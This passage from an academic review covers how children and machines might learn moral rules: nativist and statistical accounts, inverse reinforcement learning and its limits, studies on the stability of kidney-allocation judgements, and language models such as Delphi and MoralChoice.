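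### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that what children hear contains far too little information for them to work out the grammar of their language. Rex (2016), in *Gramática Moral Universal*, repeats a typical example. English speakers accept both "Sally squirted paint on the wall" and "Sally squirted the wall with paint". They also accept "Peggy poured paint on the floor", but reject "Peggy poured the floor with paint". Children master such differences even though nobody tells them that "pour" and "squirt" behave differently, and parents often approve of ungrammatical sentences. Chomsky concluded that children are born with something that rules out most of the grammars they might otherwise try.

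Dwyer and Mikhail made the same argument about morality. In *Is morality innate*, Prinz (2007) cites both on the idea of an inborn device for acquiring norms. Dwyer, Bryce Huebner and Hauser accept that adults reprimand children. But a parent who says "always keep your promises" doesn't list the exceptions, and children come to recognise them anyway. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail adds that even young children's moral competence has much in common with a legal code, including abstract theories of crime, contract and agency.

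Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, points out that this argument presupposes that people have a moral grammar. If they instead judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones, there is no need to explain how they acquired a grammar. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that children bring something besides experience to their learning, and this need not be specific to morality. A child born with the ability to notice what people are trying to do, for example, could use it to learn words and games as well as morals.

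### What adults tell children

Critics reply that children get far more help with morals than with grammar. Rex cites the psychologist Martin Hoffman's estimate that children between two and ten receive about 50 reprimands a day from their parents, or more than 15,000 a year. Parents also give reasons and often ask the child to imagine how the other person feels.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny stresses that children encounter wrong acts labelled as wrong, whereas adults don't say "Peggy poured the floor with paint" and then explain that it is bad English. Children also hear stories in which virtue is rewarded and vice punished, and they argue among themselves about how to share things, sometimes arriving at rules such as "I divide and you choose". Sterelny thinks parents organise these experiences so that children can make moral mistakes safely and learn from them.

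Rex agrees with these critics but warns that plentiful evidence alone does not refute the argument. Professional linguists have far more data about English than any child, and they still can't fully state the grammar that a five-year-old has mastered. The critics therefore have to show that the evidence is good enough for what children learn. Rex thinks it is, because moral norms such as "share your toys" and "don't hit other children" are much simpler than rules of syntax. Sripada had made this point earlier, and Mikhail replied to it with his comparison to a legal code.

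Parents state most of Gert's ten moral rules to their children. They never recite his list of morally relevant features, but they may teach some of them in passing. A mother who says "he didn't mean to" is telling her daughter that intentions matter, and one who says "we promised, but Granny is ill" is giving her an exception to the rule about keeping promises.

But such remarks may be uncommon. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of recorded conversations in which young children rarely received explicit instruction about moral rules, and the instruction they did receive was usually just "no!" or "don't!". If most of Hoffman's 50 reprimands are like this, children get many examples of wrong acts but few statements of the rules those acts break. The dispute is then about how much a child can learn from the examples alone.

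### The size principle

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that children could learn much about moral rules from examples, using a statistical principle that also helps to explain how they learn words. Theresa Lopez, a co-author, describes the word-learning evidence in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). Three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. Both meanings fitted the three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

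The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a child is trying to work out which of two rules her parents enforce. One covers 10 kinds of case, and the other covers those 10 and another 10. If her parents' examples are a random sample of the cases their rule covers, each particular case has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the wide one. In general, if a rule *h* covers |*h*| kinds of case, the probability of a particular series of *n* examples that all fall under it is:

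(1/|*h*|)ⁿ

After one example from the first 10 kinds, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1. After five such examples, the ratio is (1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The child combines this with what she believed beforehand, so if she started out thinking the wide rule four times as likely, she should now think the narrow one eight times as likely. But a single example from the other 10 kinds would rule out the narrow rule.

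This preference for the smallest rule that fits the examples is called the size principle. It explains how a child could learn the limits of a rule without being told what it does not cover. A parent may scold a boy for breaking his own promises but never for failing to stop his sister from breaking hers. His own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises, so he should infer that the rule is about what he does. Lopez similarly suggests that adults scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own, and that a few such episodes might teach him that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions.

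Nichols's *Rational rules* develops this into a general theory of moral learning. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains how the theory applies to the distinction between means and side effects. A girl might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or she might set off a fire alarm knowing that it will make him cry. People foresee the harms they intend but don't intend all the harms they foresee, so a rule against intended harm is narrower than a rule against foreseen harm. A child who heard adults object only to intended harm should infer the narrower rule. If Nichols is right, children could learn the distinction that most participants in the trolley experiments failed to state, even if nobody explained it to them.

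The calculation depends on where the examples come from. May illustrates the size principle with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting a number below six. Any of the dice could do this, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do it as a ten-sided one. Dice rolls are a random sample, whereas parents mostly comment on what a child does in front of them. A boy who often breaks promises and seldom has a chance to stop anyone else from breaking one would hear the same reprimands whichever rule his parents held, so the reprimands would give him no reason to prefer the narrow rule.

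### What people infer from examples

In *Learning social rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues tested whether people learn rules this way. They showed participants examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. Participants applied the rule to other acts that caused such an outcome, but not to failures to prevent one. To teach participants that the rule also covered such failures, the researchers had to include some among the examples.

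In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred that the rule was about acts from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone can't easily explain such quick learning, because if the wide rule is twice the size of the narrow one, one example only doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule. The participants probably already expected rules to be about acts.

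That expectation might be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it because most of the rules they meet are about acts. They call such an expectation about rules in general an overhypothesis. In one study, they taught participants either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules that also prohibited allowing it. Participants in the second group were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome. In another, three rules of this kind had a stronger effect than one. In a third, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to expect a new rule to cover accidents too.

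These studies show that experience can change the expectation. They don't show that experience created it, because the participants had already spent years following rules. Still, the idea that people learn the expectation from experience might explain why people in some small societies give intentions less weight than Westerners do. A child who grew up with many rules that held people responsible for accidents would come to expect the next rule to do the same. Researchers could test this by teaching an unfamiliar rule to people in several of those societies and checking whether they extend it to accidents.

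Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly. They told 480 adults about an island shared by two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, where about a third of each group wears ribbons. Participants then saw four ribbon-wearers from one group breaking a rule. The researchers varied how much of the island's population that group made up. If the group is a small minority, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to belong to it, unless the rule applies only to that group.

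| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Evidence for a rule about that group only, by the size principle | How often adults applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | About 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the formula implies. At 625 to 1, almost nobody without a strong prior belief should have applied the rule to the other group. Partington and colleagues also found that people inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased statistical learner would. In a similar experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. This makes it harder to explain what very young children know by the size principle, but it also counts against the idea that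 children automatically assume rules apply only within a group.

Learners also have to decide whether acts that no rule mentions are allowed. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, whereas people who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, but less so if the act might hurt someone. A child who mostly hears "don't" would therefore end up with something like Gert's system, in which people may do anything that doesn't break a rule.

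### What the statistical account leaves out

A learner who uses the size principle must already have the candidate rules in mind. To compare a rule against intended harm with one against foreseen harm, a child needs the ideas of harm and intention, and the theory doesn't explain where she gets them. A nativist can argue that these ideas are the innate part. Nichols could reply that children need them to understand any action, and that having them is far from having an innate moral grammar.

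The candidate rules in the experiments were also simpler than many moral rules. Nobody has shown that children could learn all the conditions of double effect, including the one about better alternatives, from the kinds of examples they encounter.

May argues that people wrong one another through unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays at least as often as through deliberate harm. The rules against these wrongs cover omissions and side effects, so a theory of moral learning must explain how people learn wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle allows for this, since one suitable example rules out the narrow rule, as when a husband learns that forgetting his wife's birthday hurt her. But if children meet many such cases, it is less clear why they would conclude that rules are generally about acts.

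May also objects that the theory mostly concerns what parents and society tell children, and so does not explain how people later reject what they were told. American attitudes to gay people, for example, improved within a few decades across age groups and religious denominations. May thinks this had less to do with new examples of rule-breaking than with people learning that a daughter or friend was gay and being unable to reconcile their love for her with condemning gay people in general.

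### Learning how much other people count

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) built a model that includes this kind of change. Its learner works out how much weight people give to the welfare of themselves, their relatives and everyone else, whereas the learner in Nichols's theory works out which acts a rule prohibits.

The learner starts with six principles, each of which gives a reason to care about someone:

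- The person is oneself.
- The person is a relative.
- The person belongs to one's own group.
- The person is a human being like any other.
- The person and oneself have a history of helping each other.
- The person belongs to a wider community of people who cooperate.

Everyone in the model uses these principles but weights them differently. How much one person values another is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to the pair, plus a term for any personal feeling between them. Suppose a woman gives relatives a weight of 0.4, her own group 0.2 and people in general 0.1. If we ignore cooperation and personal feeling, her brother counts for 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 and a foreign stranger for 0.1. She would rather spare her brother a loss of 10 units of welfare than the stranger a loss of 50, because 0.7 × 10 is more than 0.1 × 50. Another woman, with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2,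 would help the stranger, because 0.5 × 10 is less than 0.2 × 50.

The learner infers the weights from such choices. She observes a series of decisions and judgements in which someone trades their own welfare against another person's, or trades off the welfare of two other people. She also knows who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but has to infer who cooperates with whom. From this she estimates each person's weights and the average weights in each group. She assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most, so one odd choice does not mislead her much.

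Learning the weights a person puts on principles is much more efficient than learning how much each person values every other person. If the learner discovers that a man cares a lot about his relatives, she can predict how he will treat a cousin she has never seen. *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019), a summary of Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, presents this as an answer to the poverty of the stimulus. People's behaviour contains no explicitly moral information, but a learner who can work out their intentions, beliefs and desires can recover the values behind it.

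Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by her relatives and her own group. She soon estimated their weights accurately but remained quite unsure about the other group's. The simulation shows that such learning is possible given the six principles, but not that children learn this way. The researchers leave open whether the principles themselves are innate.

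The learner also needs values of her own, which do not follow simply from knowing what other people value. In the model, she moves her own weights towards those of the people she cares about, beginning with a parent. If she is strongly attached to her parent, she ends up with nearly the same values, and if she is less attached, her values fall somewhere between those of her parent and those of the other people she has come to value.

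She also adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. By his principles, he should care less about his child than he does, and he could resolve this conflict by giving more weight to people in general. In the simulations, attachment to a single outsider could make a learner's values much broader. Hatred of a single person could make them narrower by the same process.

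The researchers compare this adjustment with Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But Rawls would discard judgements made in anger, whereas the model adjusts to any feeling that is strong enough. It predicts how someone's values will change, but not whether the change will be an improvement.

The model also does not account for how a harm comes about. It values outcomes by how well off each person ends up, so if all six people in a trolley story were strangers to the bystander, the simulated version would rate pushing the man off the footbridge as acceptable as throwing the switch. Nichols's theory could supply the missing rules, but it would need something like these weights to decide between people when no rule settles the matter. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, later used a similar approach to learn from people's moral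 judgements how autonomous vehicles should decide.

### Cases nobody has judged

A learner who knows what a rule is for can extend it further than one who knows only the examples. *Learning social rules* objects to Nichols's account on these grounds. Sticking to the narrowest rule makes sense if rules are arbitrary, but people can ask what purpose a moral rule serves and notice when it serves that purpose badly. Someone who learns that only men may vote, and asks what voting rights are for, will have trouble finding a purpose that applies to men and not to women.

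The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx uses a similar idea to address a problem in value learning, the project of having machines infer what people value and act on it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he notes that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. People care about far more outcomes than they ever react to, including disasters that have never happened, so a machine that learned only from behaviour would have to guess how they value the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem.

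Statistics about other people can help with some of these guesses. Spotify, for instance, predicts quite well whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. But many situations are too personal for averages to be much use, and there are no statistics on unprecedented catastrophes.

People nevertheless make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health, which he almost certainly values. On this view, most of our values are instrumental, meaning that we value one thing because we believe it will bring about or protect another. A machine that knew someone's more basic values and beliefs could work out their instrumental values.

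De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome is the value it has in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. In his example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she rates the unpleasantness of the injection itself at −3, the total is 12. If she learned that she was already immune, the 15 would disappear and she would have no reason to have the injection.

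Many value-learning systems would miss this. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function (a score for each state of the world) that would explain what a person does. Given that Miriam got vaccinated, such a system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would not infer that she wants to avoid flu, or predict that she would change her mind if she learned she was immune.

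Inferring basic values from instrumental ones is harder than the reverse. Miriam may have been vaccinated because her employer insisted, or to protect her elderly father, and each explanation implies different things about her other values. The argument also doesn't show that people have only a few basic values. De Font-Reaulx mentions people who value freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a win for Liverpool, and a machine would still have to find out which of these they value for their own sake.

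On his account, a limited set of basic values would let a person value unlimited outcomes, much as a limited set of grammatical rules lets a speaker judge unlimited sentences. But grammatical rules apply to the form of a sentence, whatever the speaker believes about its effects, so "the red big dog" sounds wrong even if saying it would save someone's life. Instrumental values depend on beliefs about cause and effect, so two people with the same basic values can disagree about an outcome because they disagree about the facts, which is how Gert explained most moral disagreement. A machine would therefore have to learn what people believe as well as what they want.

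Moral rules are more like grammar in this respect, because they apply to how someone brings about an outcome. Suppose a surgeon has a new drug that would erase a sedated patient's memory of a painful procedure. Nobody has judged this case before, but a machine that knew how much the patient dislikes painful memories could predict that he would be glad to have lost this one. It could not infer from this whether people think the surgeon may give him the drug without asking. One could add that the patient values being asked for its own sake, but his dislike of pain doesn't imply this. The machine would have to learn it separately, probably from cases in which people objected when a doctor helped a patient without his consent.

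## Separating moral knowledge from error in what people do and say

If the grammar analogy is right, a machine will not learn well how people make moral judgments from their stated principles alone or from their behavior alone.

Asking people for their moral principles fails because they apply principles they cannot state, as the trolley experiments found. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty with a more ordinary question in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Many said they decided by weighting each feature of a patient and comparing the totals. When the researchers asked for the weights, these people could say only that some features mattered more than others. The researchers learned more from the reasons people gave while choosing between two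 particular patients.

People's explanations of their own morality can also be wrong, but as Emile (2010) points out in *Folk grammar and morality*, this is much harder to prove than an error about how they use their language. If a woman says she never ends a sentence with a preposition, a recording of her doing so proves her wrong. But a man who says he considers only medical need, yet keeps choosing patients with children, can reply that those choices were mistakes, and he may be right.

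Watching what people do is not enough to recover their moral rules, because people often do what they judge to be wrong. A man who disapproves of tax evasion may still pay his builder in cash to save money, and an observer would mistakenly conclude that he finds tax evasion acceptable. Linguists seldom have this problem, because speakers rarely gain anything by using a sentence they consider ungrammatical.

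### A linguist's procedure for moral judgements

A procedure for testing moral rules, modelled on how linguists test a grammar, might have six steps. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed or used several of these steps, and the rest are inferences from what linguists do.

1. Collect verdicts on minimal pairs before asking anyone for reasons. Hauser and colleagues worked in this order.
2. Repeat some of the pairs with the same people on other days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recommend this when the questions are difficult and the answers matter.
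3. Propose a rule that yields the verdicts, as Rawls and Mikhail both ask theorists to do.
4. Work out what the rule implies for new pairs, including some on which a rival rule implies something else, and collect verdicts on those. Making this a routine part of studying morals is an inference from linguistics.
5. If a prediction fails, revise the rule, or discard the verdict if separate evidence shows that something distorted it. Rawls allows theorists to discard verdicts. The demand for separate evidence is an inference from how linguists treat sentences that overload a listener's memory.
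6. Show people the rule and ask whether they stand by their verdicts. This comes from Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Leaving it until last is an inference from Hauser and colleagues' suspicion that people who learn a principle start to judge differently.

Suppose researchers want to know when people think a nurse may tell a patient's sister about his illness. They give people two stories. In one, the illness is hereditary and the sister could get treatment if she knew. In the other, she is only curious. If people accept the first disclosure and condemn the second, the researchers might propose the rule that a nurse may break a confidence to prevent serious harm.

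A rival rule, that the nurse may reveal whatever the patient would not mind her revealing, fits these verdicts equally well, since most patients would want their sisters to get treatment. The researchers therefore need a new pair of stories in which the illness is hereditary, but in one the patient has forbidden the nurse to tell his sister. If people accept the disclosure in both stories, they are probably judging by harm. If the prohibition changes their verdict, either the first rule needs an exception or the rival rule is better.

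Verdicts may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people's answers to dilemmas about allocating kidneys can change with the framing, wording and response format. It would be sensible to write each pair in several ways and trust only the differences that appear in every version.

The hardest part of the procedure is deciding whether a failed prediction means the rule is wrong or the person made a mistake. Computer scientists who try to infer values from behaviour face the same problem and have proved that observation alone cannot solve it.

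### Inferring values from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a program learns to score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method that could lead us to misread Miriam's vaccination, infers the rewards from someone's behaviour. This requires an assumption about how well the person pursues what they value. A common one is that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If a man values one option at 3 and another at 2, he takes the first with probability *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*²), or about 73 per cent of the time.

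This assumption allows for occasional slips but not for systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still loses sleep and misses the deadline. She wanted neither outcome, but she underestimated the work, as people usually do.

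A record of someone's choices can leave many questions open. For example, every Friday after work, Daniel can visit his mother in her care home or go to the pub. He enjoys the pub at once, but any satisfaction from visiting his mother comes the next day. He goes to the pub four Fridays in a row.

| Account of Daniel | Value of pub | Value of visit | How he chooses | Why he goes to the pub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
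| Rational | 6 | 2 | Takes the higher value | 6 is more than 2 |
| Perverse | −6 | −2 | Takes the lower value | −6 is less than −2 |
| Biased | 6 | 10 | Halves whatever he must wait for, then takes the higher value | 6 is more than 5 |

The three accounts fit the record equally well but imply different ways of helping Daniel. A machine that serves his values should book him a table at the pub if he is rational, but drive him to the care home if he is perverse or biased.

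More observation may not show which account is right. Suppose that every Monday, Daniel promises his mother a visit on Friday. The biased account predicts this, because on Monday he has to wait for either option and so compares 5 with 3. But the rational account also fits if we assume that Daniel enjoys the gratitude he gets for promising. The perverse account then fits too, if we reverse every value in the rational account and assume that Daniel chooses the option with the lowest value.

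Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which contains all the person's biases and turns those values into behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, since a planner could produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward. They assume that the machine can already predict everything the person will do, so further observation would not help it.

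Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. By this measure, the perverse account is about as simple as the rational one. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

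so reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. This adds little to the program. An account on which Daniel values nothing and just does what he does is also among the simplest. A sensible account, by contrast, must specify each of his biases and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it more complex than the empty one.

That last argument is weaker than the rest. The statement "everything happens as it does" also fits every observation in physics, yet few people conclude that preferring simple theories cannot help physicists find the laws of nature. A sensible account of Daniel might be long and still be the shortest way to generate all his behaviour. But this reply does little to exclude the perverse account, which is only about two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

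Someone who only wants to predict Daniel's Fridays does not have to choose between the accounts. The Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly says that we attribute preferences to people to find out what they want and satisfy it, which is a different aim from predicting them better. The difficulty therefore matters most to someone who wants to act on what Daniel values.

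Collecting people's verdicts instead of their choices reduces the problem. Daniel can say that he ought to have visited his mother, which counts against the rational account. LaCroix (2022) argues more generally in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that reliably aligning a machine's values with people's requires communication in language, because the problem is mainly that one party lacks information the other has. But speech is behaviour too, and Daniel might say this only because it sounds good. Using his statement as evidence requires assuming that people usually mean what they say when they have nothing to gain by lying.

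Even a sincere verdict can have more than one explanation. A woman who condemns pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people may be correctly applying a rule against using someone's body as a means. Or she may believe in saving as many lives as possible but have let her horror at the shove distort her judgement.

### Assumptions about human error

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Observing behavior and favoring simple explanations are not enough to produce this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share further assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest. They compare their result to Hume's argument about deriving an "ought" from an "is".

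Shah and colleagues tested some assumptions of this kind. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, so that a machine can compare many choices. This does not rule out the perverse account, because someone could consistently pursue the opposite of their values. They therefore also assumed either that the person chooses nearly optimally or that the machine has already been told what the person values in some situations. For example, a machine might be told that Daniel wants to keep his dental appointments. If it then observed him cancelling them whenever a friend suggested lunch, it could learn that he gives too much weight to immediate pleasure and allow for this on Fridays.

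Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated agents moving around a grid, with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning an agent's bias could produce better estimates of its rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But they used a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, and the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases. Even their first assumption is strong, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

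Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and matches his bet. She may want to win his money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and, judging by how confidently he has been playing, expect to lose. She acts rationally in both cases, though her values are opposite. An observer could tell the cases apart if they could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence.

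This resembles Mikhail's search for operative principles. But researchers could not use a process in Alice's brain this way without first knowing what it represented.

### How often people change their verdicts

Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable moral verdicts are by asking the same people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs in each session appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed the answers of 52 people, who saw each of the six pairs twice per session.

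Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The other three were controversial. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. People chose A 53 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered consistently on all six pairs.

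These figures are higher than they may sound, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer slightly less than half the time. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24). A survey that asks each question once would not detect this inconsistency.

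Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They could go back before confirming each choice, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people wavered more when the two patients' totals were close. This is inconvenient for researchers, who learn most about a person's weights from close calls. To find out how many years of life someone thinks a dependant is worth, for example, they have to ask about patients whose totals are nearly equal.

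Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session of a person's answers, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people about 73 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ from their earlier selves, because the models of the same person used only one session each and so were likely to be less accurate than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Even when a simulated person followed fixed rules perfectly, the single-session models agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

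Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the features favoured different answers. They also trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent weights both varied a lot than for people who were stable in both respects.

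People also give unstable answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

Some apparent inconsistency may come from the models fitted to people's judgments. Many of these models add up weighted features, so a second child counts for as much as the first. But one of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought losing a parent was so terrible that it made little difference whether one child suffered it or two. Another counted dependants only if they were young. Half of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. A person could apply one of these rules perfectly and still look erratic when modelled this way.

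People also differ in which rules they use. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), models of individuals predicted choices about kidney allocation better than a model of the group did.

### Deciding which verdicts are errors

In their study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied more and more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers the better evidence, or working out what they thought, which would favour the later ones. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues call for methods that also collect people's reasons.

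The reasons people give can also be misleading. In the same study, the people with the most stable answers rated the features in ways that matched their choices least well, probably because they relied on few features but rated many as important. The difference was only marginally significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead.

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds while explaining themselves. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Anyone who calls this change an improvement has to think that quality of life is a good reason for giving someone a kidney, which is a moral opinion.

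Linguists and Rawls would handle doubtful verdicts differently. The table applies their standards to a woman who has just chosen between two kidney patients.

| Reason for doubt | Treating her as a linguist treats a speaker | Rawls's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| She was exhausted | Discard the verdict if she answers differently when rested | Discard it |
| She hesitated | Keep it as evidence of a borderline case | Discard it, because she was not certain |
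| One patient is her brother | Keep it if her principles favour relatives | Discard it, because she has a personal stake |
| She calmly gives one race less weight | Keep it as part of her moral system | Discard it, because she does not care equally about both patients |

Fatigue is the easiest case, because the woman can correct the verdict herself after a night's sleep. But Rawls would exclude her preference for her brother even if she held it for the rest of her life.

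Hesitation is harder to classify as moral knowledge or error. Rawls's demand for certainty would exclude many of the close calls that reveal the most about the weight a person gives to different moral considerations. *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that capturing moral uncertainty may require models that match how often people choose each option, instead of predicting a single answer. On that approach, it is useful to know that a person picks patient A six times out of ten. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

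Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed suspected that they favoured patients with children because of their own experience as parents, and hoped that an AI would be more objective. Neither standard clearly settles whether they were right to worry. They had nothing to gain from their choices, so Rawls's ban on personal stakes would not exclude them, and a linguist would keep their verdicts as part of their competence. Perhaps they were merely siding with people like themselves, or perhaps they understood better than others what a child loses when a parent dies. Researchers could ask childless people about the same patients to find out whether parenthood makes a difference, but they would still have to decide whether it makes people's judgement better or worse.

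Researchers who only want to describe how a person judges can do as linguists do and keep any verdict the person would stand by when rested and informed. If a hospital is going to use the verdicts to allocate kidneys, someone must also decide whose judgements count and under what conditions. Researchers could at least test whether that decision changes the result. For example, in the pair that divided people 53 to 47, dropping every hesitant verdict might give the kidney to patient B, in which case whoever made the rule about hesitation would have determined who received it.

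## What language models learn about human moral judgement

A language model is a computer program that learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Nobody programs the rules of grammar into it, yet it produces grammatical English. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that such models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, even from amounts of text that a child might encounter. The text used to train models is also full of people accusing, excusing and advising one another, so a model might learn to make moral judgements in much the same way.

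### Teaching by cases and testing by rules

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained to predict Americans' moral judgements, and they published a journal version of the work in 2025. They trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, many of them made by online workers. The collection contained verdicts but no moral theory. Jiang and colleagues based this approach on the procedure that Rawls published in 1951.

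Delphi handled some minimal pairs well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong. In the 2021 version, people who checked its verdicts agreed with up to 92.1 per cent of them. But its builders reported that the verdicts showed little awareness of other cultures and reproduced common prejudices. An online worker judging a one-line situation has not heard both sides, so few entries in the Norm Bank would meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgements. A model that learns to predict those entries will learn the workers' prejudices along with their moral knowledge.

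Nino Scherrer and colleagues started from rules instead when they published MoralChoice in 2023 as a test for models, not training material. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 1,367 short scenarios, each offering two actions. Human annotators marked which of Gert's ten rules each action breaks. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better. In the other 680, both actions break some rule, as when someone must respect or refuse a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Scherrer and colleagues gave the test to 28 models, most of which chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones.

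These labels answer only the first of Gert's ten questions, about which rule an act breaks, and they leave out his publicity test. One of the clear scenarios is a choice between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them. Nearly everyone would say "help", but for Gert helping is usually an ideal, so a passer-by who walks on may break no rule if someone else could help. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the clear scenarios without distinguishing what morality requires from what it encourages.

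### Right answers without moral competence

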